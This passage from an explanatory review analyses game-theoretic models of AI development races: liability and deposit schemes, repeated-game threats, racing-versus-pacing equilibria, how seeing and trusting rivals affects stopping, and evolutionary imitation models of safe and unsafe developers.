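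Tan's main remedy is to make the leader pay a private liability if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel. With a liability X and S = 0, a player deploys first only if

V > [I + (1 − π)X]/π.

The two players together gain from deployment only if V is above [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, because a disaster costs each of them D. The two thresholds are equal when X = 2D. In the example with D = 50, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25, and a liability of 50 raises it to 13.75, so a partial liability helps too. (An earlier draft from December 2025, *The Suicide Region*, had a different formula that gave a required liability of zero in a winner-take-all race. Tan replaced it in May 2026.)

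The 2D rule covers only the two players' losses. If a disaster also caused losses of E to everyone else, the liability would have to be 2D + E. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for the end of the world, and thinks the rule is more useful for severe disasters that people would survive.

Nobody could collect a fine after an existential disaster, so Tan proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The formula above is for a liability that developers pay only if the AGI proves unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If an uncertified developer is certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 20 deters it as much as a liability of 100. The deposit can therefore be smaller than the 2D rule requires, but the scheme protects people only if the certifier can tell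 a safe system from a dangerous one.

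## Can the threat of a future race hold developers to a safe pace?

Real developers release one system after another, so each can make its restraint depend on what its rival did last time. Game theorists have long known that this can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two-developer example with a 20% chance of disaster (d = 0.2) repeats indefinitely. In each round, a developer gets R = 0.50 if both pay for safety, T = 0.64 if it skips safety while its rival pays, and P = 0.40 if both skip. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each pays for safety until anyone skips it, then skips it forever.

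Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Paying in every round is worth R/(1 − w). Skipping now, with mutual skipping ever after, is worth T + wP/(1 − w). The developer keeps paying if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58. Cheating gains 0.14 once and loses 0.10 in every later round, so the later rounds together must count for at least 1.4 times as much as this one.

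The threat is stronger when the danger, d, is greater. At d = 0.3 the required weight falls to 0.29, and at d = 0.1 it rises to 0.81. With no danger, the threat has no effect, because developers do no worse when both skip safety than when both pay for it. Skipping in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are, so repetition makes safety possible but doesn't guarantee it.

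The weight w reflects both patience and the chance of another round. In the experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, and each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. Given the payoffs, the threshold for lasting cooperation is 35%, so such cooperation is possible in theory.

### When winning ends the game

The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. No one can punish a developer for skipping safety in that round, so both skip it. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to pay for safety in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

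A similar problem arises when one side can win the race for good. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, argues that if one side can eliminate the other, a prisoner's dilemma is no longer one, because there is no second round.

Abraham and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which AGI ends the game but nobody knows when it will arrive. In each round, each of two countries chooses caution or acceleration, and AGI arrives with probability h. As in their one-shot model, A − B is the advantage of being first, x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and both countries suffer a loss of c if either is accelerating when AGI arrives.

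Suppose for now that the countries earn nothing until then. A country that cheats improves its odds only if AGI arrives in that same round, because its rival accelerates from the next round on. But from the moment it cheats, someone will be accelerating whenever AGI does arrive, so both countries are certain to pay c. Grim trigger therefore sustains caution if

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With x = 0.2 and A − B = 1, mutual caution in the one-shot game required c to be above 0.3. In the repeated game, c only has to be above 0.03 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but above 0.27 if it has a 90% chance. The threat of a future race therefore works well while AGI is distant, but hardly at all when AGI is close and developers would need it most.

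Income earned before AGI arrives can also make the threat ineffective. Suppose an accelerating country earns 0.05 more in each round before arrival, whatever its rival does. With h = 10%, the countries expect nine such rounds, and the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.48. That is higher than in the one-shot game, because a cautious country now gives up income in every round.

### Racing and pacing

In that model, a country that accelerates for one round gains no lasting lead, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), firms keep the leads they build.

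At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate never falls as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

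A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(αA₁ − βA₂),

where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. They discount the future at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold. They can pace, which means developing at speed g and staying on the threshold, or race at full speed. For each unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

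Pacing = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

Racing = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give the race the same value as the actual hazard does. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, λ equals that hazard. If the hazard grows with distance, λ is a weighted average of the hazard over the course of the race, with earlier dates counting for more.

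Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, not its history. They find three regimes, shown here for one of the paper's cases (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5).

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
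| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

### What breaks each equilibrium

The lower cutoff is where racing and pacing are worth the same to two firms that act alike. Racing together makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but brings a hazard of λ.

Below this cutoff, a firm prefers mutual racing to pacing, so the threat of a race can't deter it. It can break any plan for permanent pacing by racing forever, and the worst its rival can do in reply is to race too.

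The upper cutoff comes from a different deviation. Suppose a firm on the threshold is ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed g, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α, with no offsetting gain from a slower rival, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. When λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down for a while is worth it, so racing in all circumstances can't be an equilibrium.

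The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because a firm that slows alone suffers from its rival's progress, while firms that slow together spare each other that harm. If rivals took no business from each other (β = 0), the cutoffs would be the same and trust would not matter.

It helps to compare this with a game in which the firms can't respond to each other. Suppose each must commit at the start to racing or pacing forever, and the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. The model's payoffs then imply:

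| Hazard | Race while rival paces | Both pace | Both race | Pace while rival races | Game with commitment | Stable when firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would like to race while its rival paces, which would give it a payoff of 0.417. But the rival sees the firm speed up and responds at once, so the firm gets only the 0.345 from mutual racing. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rounds so short that w is almost 1, and the condition for cooperation reduces to R > P. The result depends on the rival noticing immediately, because a firm that could hide its progress would have time to build a lead.

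At a hazard of 1.2, the bad equilibrium disappears when firms can respond to each other. If a firm slows down from a tie, its rival becomes the leader, and at this hazard a leader has its own reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle regime with a hazard that grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the other. If the leader slows to speed 0.5 while the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

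Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its current profit. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, slowing down first is worth only 0.340, because the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. If the follower will keep to a safe pace once the two are level, slowing down first is worth about 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

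The units in this example are abstract, but if one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year. At full speed, each firm's progress adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. The hazard cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, the firms would race even though the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 55%.

The firms accept so much danger because they count only their own lost profits.

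### When a leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. It has no reason to hold back, because the leader sets the level of danger and a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. The leader may pace or pause until the other firm draws level, race a little further before doing so, or never wait.

A wider gap makes waiting less attractive, since the leader would have to hold back for longer and give up a bigger advantage. In the same example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the model's formulas imply that a leader on the safety threshold waits if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races forever if its lead is bigger. A leader with a lead of about 0.29 earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. Once the hazard is above the upper cutoff, however, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how far behind its rival is.

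Firms also won't wait if they are too far above the threshold. Two firms that are level with each other but ahead of safety would have to pause until it caught up, and in the meantime their profits wouldn't grow and the danger would continue. In the same example, they would pause only if safety could catch up in less than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the ten-year scale. If it would take longer, both would rather keep racing, even though they would have been better off never leaving the threshold.

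The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed hazard, but developers may find it easier to agree on a safe pace before their systems are well beyond what they can make safe. After that point, they would first have to go through a dangerous pause.

### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms that pace grow faster and reduces what they would gain by racing. It also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions this effect never outweighs the reduced gain from racing.

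For example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Racing can still remain stable when safety advances almost as fast as capability, because the danger of racing shrinks along with the gain. Suppose again that the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold. At g = 0.99, a racing firm gains very little over a pacing one, but it also rises above the threshold so slowly that it faces very little danger for a long time.

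In the example, if the hazard rises by 3 for each unit of distance, racing is an equilibrium at every rate of safety progress, g. If it rises by more than 4, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety progress is fast enough. Investment in safety research can therefore make pacing more valuable without removing the need for developers to trust each other.

More patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. In the case with an effective hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises it to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer stable. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

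Very patient firms may not choose to pace, though. When the hazard is constant and in the middle regime, and r + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium that pays both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Each firm's profits grow so fast during its own turn that it is willing to wait for the next one, and the threat of a permanent race deters it from racing out of turn. This is possible, for example, when α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6. Rivals who can cooperate might therefore agree to take turns racing, which is profitable but dangerous, instead of keeping to a safe pace.

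### Which threats are believable

Fudenberg and Koh also study strategies that depend on the whole history of the race. One is grim trigger, in which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, after which both race forever. The firms can have different profit functions, but each firm's profit must grow at a rate of at least α in its own capability. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to mutual racing at every capability level they will reach.

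The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable by ensuring that, after a breach, each firm would want to race if its rival did. If the hazard could rise above (1 − g)α, a leader might prefer to slow down, and its rival would know that the threatened race might never happen. In the main model, pacing is still an equilibrium at higher hazards because a leader has its own reasons to hold back.

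The condition has to hold for both firms, so the threat can't hold a firm to a safe pace if it benefits unusually from a race. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's usual values, pacing is worth 0.40 to an ordinary firm and mutual racing 0.345. If the other firm has α = 3 instead of 2, pacing is worth 0.50 to it and racing 0.526, so it would break the agreement even knowing that a permanent race would follow.

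The condition also has to hold at every later level of capability, so a permanent agreement can fail even if both firms would prefer pacing today. If both expect a future advance to make racing much more profitable, neither can rely on the other to keep pacing after that point.

Under grim trigger, a single mistake or false alarm starts a race that never ends. Both firms might then want to forgive the breach, and if they expect to forgive it, the threat is weaker. The simpler pacing equilibrium avoids this problem because a firm that gets ahead faces a rival that races only until it catches up, and then both can return to pacing. In the main model, this forgiving response sustains pacing at every hazard at which grim trigger does.

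Below the lower cutoff, threats that depend on past behavior can't keep both firms pacing permanently, because a firm can always get at least as much as it would if both raced. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough and start tied at the threshold, the only possible outcome is that they race forever.

At higher hazards, a firm can partly protect itself by pausing alone. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so it has a reason to return to the threshold and pace there for a while. The pausing firm can therefore count on a minimum payoff. A sufficiently dangerous course would give the firms less than that, so it cannot be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. Their proof covers firms that start level on the threshold, with g above 0.5 and r above α.

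### Where the threat may fail

Nobody wins the race in this model. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it keeps developing and can still respond. If a lead could become decisive, the threat of a later race might come too late to matter, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues when AGI is close. Gan's model includes a prize for winning, but it fixes each laboratory's division of resources over time, so laboratories can't threaten each other. Neither this model nor Gan's shows how well threats work when a race is both continuous and winnable.

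The model also has only two firms. With more, a single firm that refused to keep to a safe pace could set off a race among all of them. The others would have to decide whether to punish it by racing or keep to the safe pace without it.

In the model, both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that the true hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm expects mutual racing to be worth 0.417, more than the 0.40 it would get from pacing, so its rival's threat to race doesn't deter it. By the time it learns that it was wrong, both firms may be too far above the threshold to turn back.

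Finally, the model assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed that the firms can't change. Developers actually do much of the safety research themselves, and a shared threshold gives each of them a reason to leave that work to the other. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.40 to 0.417 for each firm, whoever pays for the research. If the research cost 0.02, neither firm would pay for it alone, because each would gain only about 0.017, even though their combined gain would be about 0.033. So firms that had agreed on a safe speed could still spend too little on making faster development safe.

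## Does it help if rivals can see and trust each other?

Seeing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether developers can respond to each other during the race. In the 2013 model they can't, and a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. If developers can adjust as they go, each can show restraint when it sees its rival doing so.

### Learning that the race is close

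Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the 2013 model's three information conditions in a race between two states that also depends on luck. The higher the decisiveness, m, the less luck matters. Knowing no one's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own (private information), but luck can reverse the safety ranking of private and public information.

When enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6. At m = 6, a state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 65% of the time, and one that scores 0.5 higher wins 95%. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies to races where a fairly small lead is likely to decide the winner.

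The payoffs in the model show where luck helps. These are the chances of disaster when both states know both capabilities and enmity is 0.9:

| Decisiveness | States are level | One state is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No luck (the 2013 model) | 100% | 44% |
| m = 6 | 63% | 46% |
| m = 3 | 26% | 17% |

When luck plays a moderate part in who wins, equal rivals have much less reason to cut safety. In an uneven race, adding luck doesn't improve safety at first, because the laggard, who is less careful, now sometimes wins. When capabilities are secret, states can't tell whether their race is close, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as luck increases, these states raise their safety more slowly than they would if capabilities were known.

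Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and the work had become secret and better funded. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agreement, because developers would be hiding their progress when a broken promise would matter most.

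They also offer four historical cases, one for each combination of secret or public capabilities and a small or large gap. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, hoping to discourage the United States. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that are openly far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up.

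These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because building missiles quickly isn't the same as building them carelessly, and the Americans in 1957 were misinformed, which is worse than knowing nothing. The missile case better supports the narrower claim that boasts nobody can check may provoke a rival instead of deterring it.

### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, a model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can respond to each other. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't restart. The danger ends once both have stopped.

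Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as the gain in profit from further progress outweighs the risk that the hazard ends that profit. Let T be the level of technology at which this is no longer true for two firms with equal technology. If one firm stops at T, the other sees this and stops too. Both firms know this, so neither goes past T. The same argument works for more than two firms.

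The technology also always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress, because in this model a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to continue.

One of the paper's examples shows how much danger these limits allow. A firm's progress increases the value of its product at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, a firm that advances alone also wins customers from its rival, which adds another 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The chance of disaster before the firms stop is then:

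| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best level for both, if they could bind themselves to stop together | 1.01 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Lower limit in any equilibrium | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit in any equilibrium | 3.47 | 0.8 | 78% |

When both firms advance together, neither gains customers, so their profits grow at only 0.3. But each firm considers what it would gain by continuing alone, so it keeps going until the hazard reaches 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as the behaviour of a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. In the equilibrium they calculate for a moderately competitive market like this one, both firms stop at the upper limit, so perfect visibility does end the race, but very late.

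The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the technology stayed dangerous after both firms stopped, stopping would protect them less. The upper limit in this example disappears under the adjusted rule that Fudenberg and Koh give for that case.

### When the news arrives late

Now suppose when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls further behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes.

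The paper's main example uses the pacing model's profit function, with α = 0.5 for a firm's own progress and β = 0.25 for its rival's. The discount rate r is 0.1, and the hazard λ is 1 while anyone is developing. For each unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.18 if both race forever. If it stops and its rival never finds out, it gets 0.74.

Let ω be the rate at which the news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω. Endless racing is an equilibrium when

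ω < rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. The average delay would have to be more than 15 units of time, although a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster strikes. A firm will stop first even when the news will probably come too late, because the small chance of a safe future is worth so much more than a short race. At a hazard of 0.6, the critical delay falls to seven units.

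Faster news rules out endless racing but doesn't make the firms stop immediately. Each would rather stop second, because whoever stops second ends up with the better technology. So each waits for the other to stop, and both continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect visibility. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in the news, because a firm won't risk disaster for long to gain a small lead.

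### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop after getting the news. Fudenberg and Koh represent trust as the probability p that the rival is rational, where an irrational rival never stops. A rational rival cares only about its own profit, so trust in this sense doesn't involve goodwill.

If news takes two units of time on average and the other numbers stay the same, rational firms might stop in either of two ways.

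The two firms might both stop at an agreed moment, but each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational, stopping on time is worth 10 and waiting for proof is worth 5.45. If the rival is irrational, stopping on time is worth 0.74 and waiting, which then means racing forever, is worth 1.18. Compared with waiting, stopping on time therefore gains 4.55 if the rival is rational and loses 0.44 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 8.7%.

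Alternatively, one firm might stop first and hope that the other follows. If the rival is rational, stopping first is worth 3.24, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. The possible loss is again 0.44, but the gain is only 2.07, so p has to be at least 17.4%.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
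| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and endless racing between them becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the last row, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (k/ℓ)², where ℓ = p/(1 − p) is the odds that a rival is rational and k is the value of ℓ at the threshold. At p = 50%, that chance is at most about 4%.

That figure covers only pairs of rational firms, which can coordinate if they trust each other. If each firm actually has a 50% chance of being irrational, then in three out of four pairs at least one firm never stops, and disaster follows whatever the other does.

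The thresholds are low partly because the example assumes extreme danger. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless p is at least 38%.

### How faster detection can prevent an early stop

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also makes it cheaper to wait for proof, which undermines a plan to stop together. With the hazard back at 1, the two thresholds move in opposite directions:

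| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 unit | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 units | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Suppose two firms each think the other is 8.3% likely to be rational. If news takes four units of time to arrive, they can agree to stop now, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes one or two units, each would rather wait for that proof, and neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so every equilibrium is a race until disaster. At half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, but the paper's limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 90%. With instant news, the limit is 30%.

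So partial improvements in monitoring can destroy an agreement that worked when monitoring was poor. In this example, that happens only if firms put the chance that their rival is rational, p, between about 7% and 12%. If p is higher, improved monitoring makes firms willing to stop first before the plan to stop together fails. If p is below about 4.7%, no speed of detection makes stopping first worthwhile.

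### How long a rival can hide its progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the Fudenberg and Koh paper on racing and pacing, contains a different kind of delay. Each firm develops models internally and deploys them after a fixed lag L. Its rival sees them only then, and profits and danger also depend only on deployed models. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unseen for L units of time. By the time its rival responds, the firm's lead will have grown to (1 − g)L, where g is the speed at which safety advances.

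The lag matters most at the intermediate level of risk, where both racing and pacing were stable with instant observation. Pacing remains stable there only if the lag L is below the value at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing forever.

The example from the pacing model has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of profit. The paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

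B(L) = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L)(1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

The cheater discounts profits at an effective rate of 2.4 while its rival is still pacing and 2.9 once the rival races too. These rates combine impatience, danger and the growth of profits. Cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an ordinary race, if the rival notices immediately, and 0.417 if it never does. B(L), the value of cheating when the rival takes L to notice, reaches 0.40 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L ≈ 0.61. A firm that hid its progress for that long would gain a lead of about 0.30 and eventually earn two and a half times as much as its rival.

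The limit changes quickly with the hazard. The last column again assumes that one unit of time is ten years.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 8.7 |

Developers can't sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is below 0.5, but they can at every lag when it is above 1. They need to see each other soonest when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

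Real developers probably need shorter lags than this model suggests, because it assumes that a hidden AI system does nothing until its release. A real laboratory could use the system to speed up its own research and build a bigger lead. The system might also cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verification makes it harder for a state to build a large lead before others react, so the state gains less by breaking an agreement, even if it does so suddenly.

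### Capability, speed and intentions

Much of the disagreement about transparency comes from treating different kinds of information as one. Developers can judge how close the race is from information about capability. If they have all already committed to a course, a close race gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. In the pacing model, a close race is instead a reason for restraint, because a developer with a small lead loses little by waiting for its rival. Publishing capabilities is therefore safer when developers can also respond to each other.

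A developer needs to know how fast its rivals are moving to return their restraint or punish a breach. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments face a prisoner's dilemma if they can't monitor each other. An inspector could in principle support an agreement by confirming that each developer was keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing who was ahead or telling close rivals how close they were. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for such checks weren't yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

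Intentions are the hardest to observe. A laboratory with idle chips may be waiting for safety research or preparing its next training run. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops reveals its intentions completely because it can't restart. Real developers can restart, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit on technology no longer holds once they can. The threat to resume might lead developers to stop earlier or to race for longer.

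Learning a rival's intentions isn't always reassuring. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that cares a lot about avoiding disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival cares little about it. They also suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes small leads are decisive, even if it doesn't believe this itself. In that case, it would help to know what the rival actually believes, but inspections of chips and data centres can't reveal that.

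## Do imitators and people in experiments choose safety?

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out their best reply to each other. In evolutionary game theory, they tend instead to copy whoever earns more, as the modelled researchers do in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. That may be closer to how a company behaves when it can't calculate the odds of a disaster but can see which rivals are making money.

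### A race among imitators

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts built an evolutionary model of an AI race in *To regulate or not*, and several later papers extend it. Developers from a large population meet in pairs, and each pair runs a race of W steps. Safe development costs c per round and advances one step. Unsafe development avoids that cost and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. In each round, the two developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together.

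Each developer bears only its own risk. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. An inspector may also catch an unsafe developer in any round, and the developer then earns nothing in that round.

From time to time, a developer with payoff f₁ looks at another with payoff f₂ and copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

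β measures how strongly earnings influence whether one developer copies another. At β = 0, a developer has a 50% chance of copying the other, whatever either earns. At a high β, it almost always copies a developer that earns more than it does. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

If such experiments are rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. The likelier direction of change then depends on whether a lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In a large population, the safe developer is more likely to succeed if R + S is greater than T + P, in the notation used earlier for the four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same test for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either option. Change can be very slow, and the test does not measure its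 speed.

### A short race for a large prize

Suppose the prize is so large and so close that income from the market hardly matters. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, and an unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds to finish. If we set the payoff to each of two safe developers at 1, the four payoffs are

R = 1, S = 0, T = 2s(1 − p), P = s(1 − p).

Two unsafe developers split the prize, as two safe ones do, but they get it s times as fast if they avoid a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize.

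Mutual safety is better for both developers when 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads when 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two values, the developers would all do better if everyone chose safety, but unsafe development spreads. At s = 1.5 the band runs from 0.33 to 0.78, as in the paper. In the paper's simulations at that speed, unsafe developers take over when p is 0.6 and safe ones when it is 0.9. Leaving out the market makes little difference, since the band runs from 0.33 to 0.77 with the full payoffs and the paper's other values (b = 4, c = 1, W = 100, B = 10,000 and a 50% chance of being caught in each round).

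The same payoffs also show which game the developers are playing.

| Private risk, p (s = 1.5) | Game | Better for both | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Assurance game | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Assurance game | Safe | Safe |

In the third row, two developers that agreed to be safe would both have reason to keep the agreement, but a population of imitators would still drift away from safety. In the last row, an unsafe population is an equilibrium, so developers that calculated their best replies would stay unsafe, but imitators are more likely to leave that state than to return to it.

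The lower threshold comes entirely from counting payoffs per round. If developers cared only about the size of the prize and not how soon they got it, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero. Much of the advantage of speed in the model therefore comes from getting the benefits of AI sooner.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which is safe in the first round and then copies what the rival did in the previous round. This kind of threat can sustain safety in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in a short race. The unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round that the conditional developer never makes up, and too little income remains after that for the punishment to cost the rival much.

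More rivals make matters worse. With N developers in each race, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises to

1 − 1/(NHs), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, that is 0.94 for five developers. One unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

### Long races, where speed may be better

In a long race the prize is so distant that income from the market decides what spreads. Take the same values of b, c and s, with a 50% chance in each round that the inspector catches an unsafe developer. The average payoffs per round are then:

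| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.2(1 − p) | 1.5(1 − p) |

A safe developer does well against an unsafe one because it gets the whole market whenever the inspector catches its rival. Safety spreads at every level of risk, since 2.8 is always greater than 2.7(1 − p). But when p is below 0.33, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. This reverses the dilemma, because imitation leads developers to safety even though they would profit more from speed.

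Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less. I'd be wary of that advice, because their measure of social welfare is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else. At p = 0.1, unsafe development earns each developer 0.35 more per round than safe development. If each unsafe developer also caused more than 0.35 of expected harm to users or bystanders per round, safety would be the better choice.

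Without inspections, the conditional strategy spreads from p = 0.25, although mutual safety is better only from p = 0.5. The thresholds differ because the payoffs assume that a conditional developer never suffers a setback, even when it has copied an unsafe rival in every round but the first. If conditional developers ran the same risk as their rivals, both thresholds would be 0.5.

### Penalties, rewards and well-connected developers

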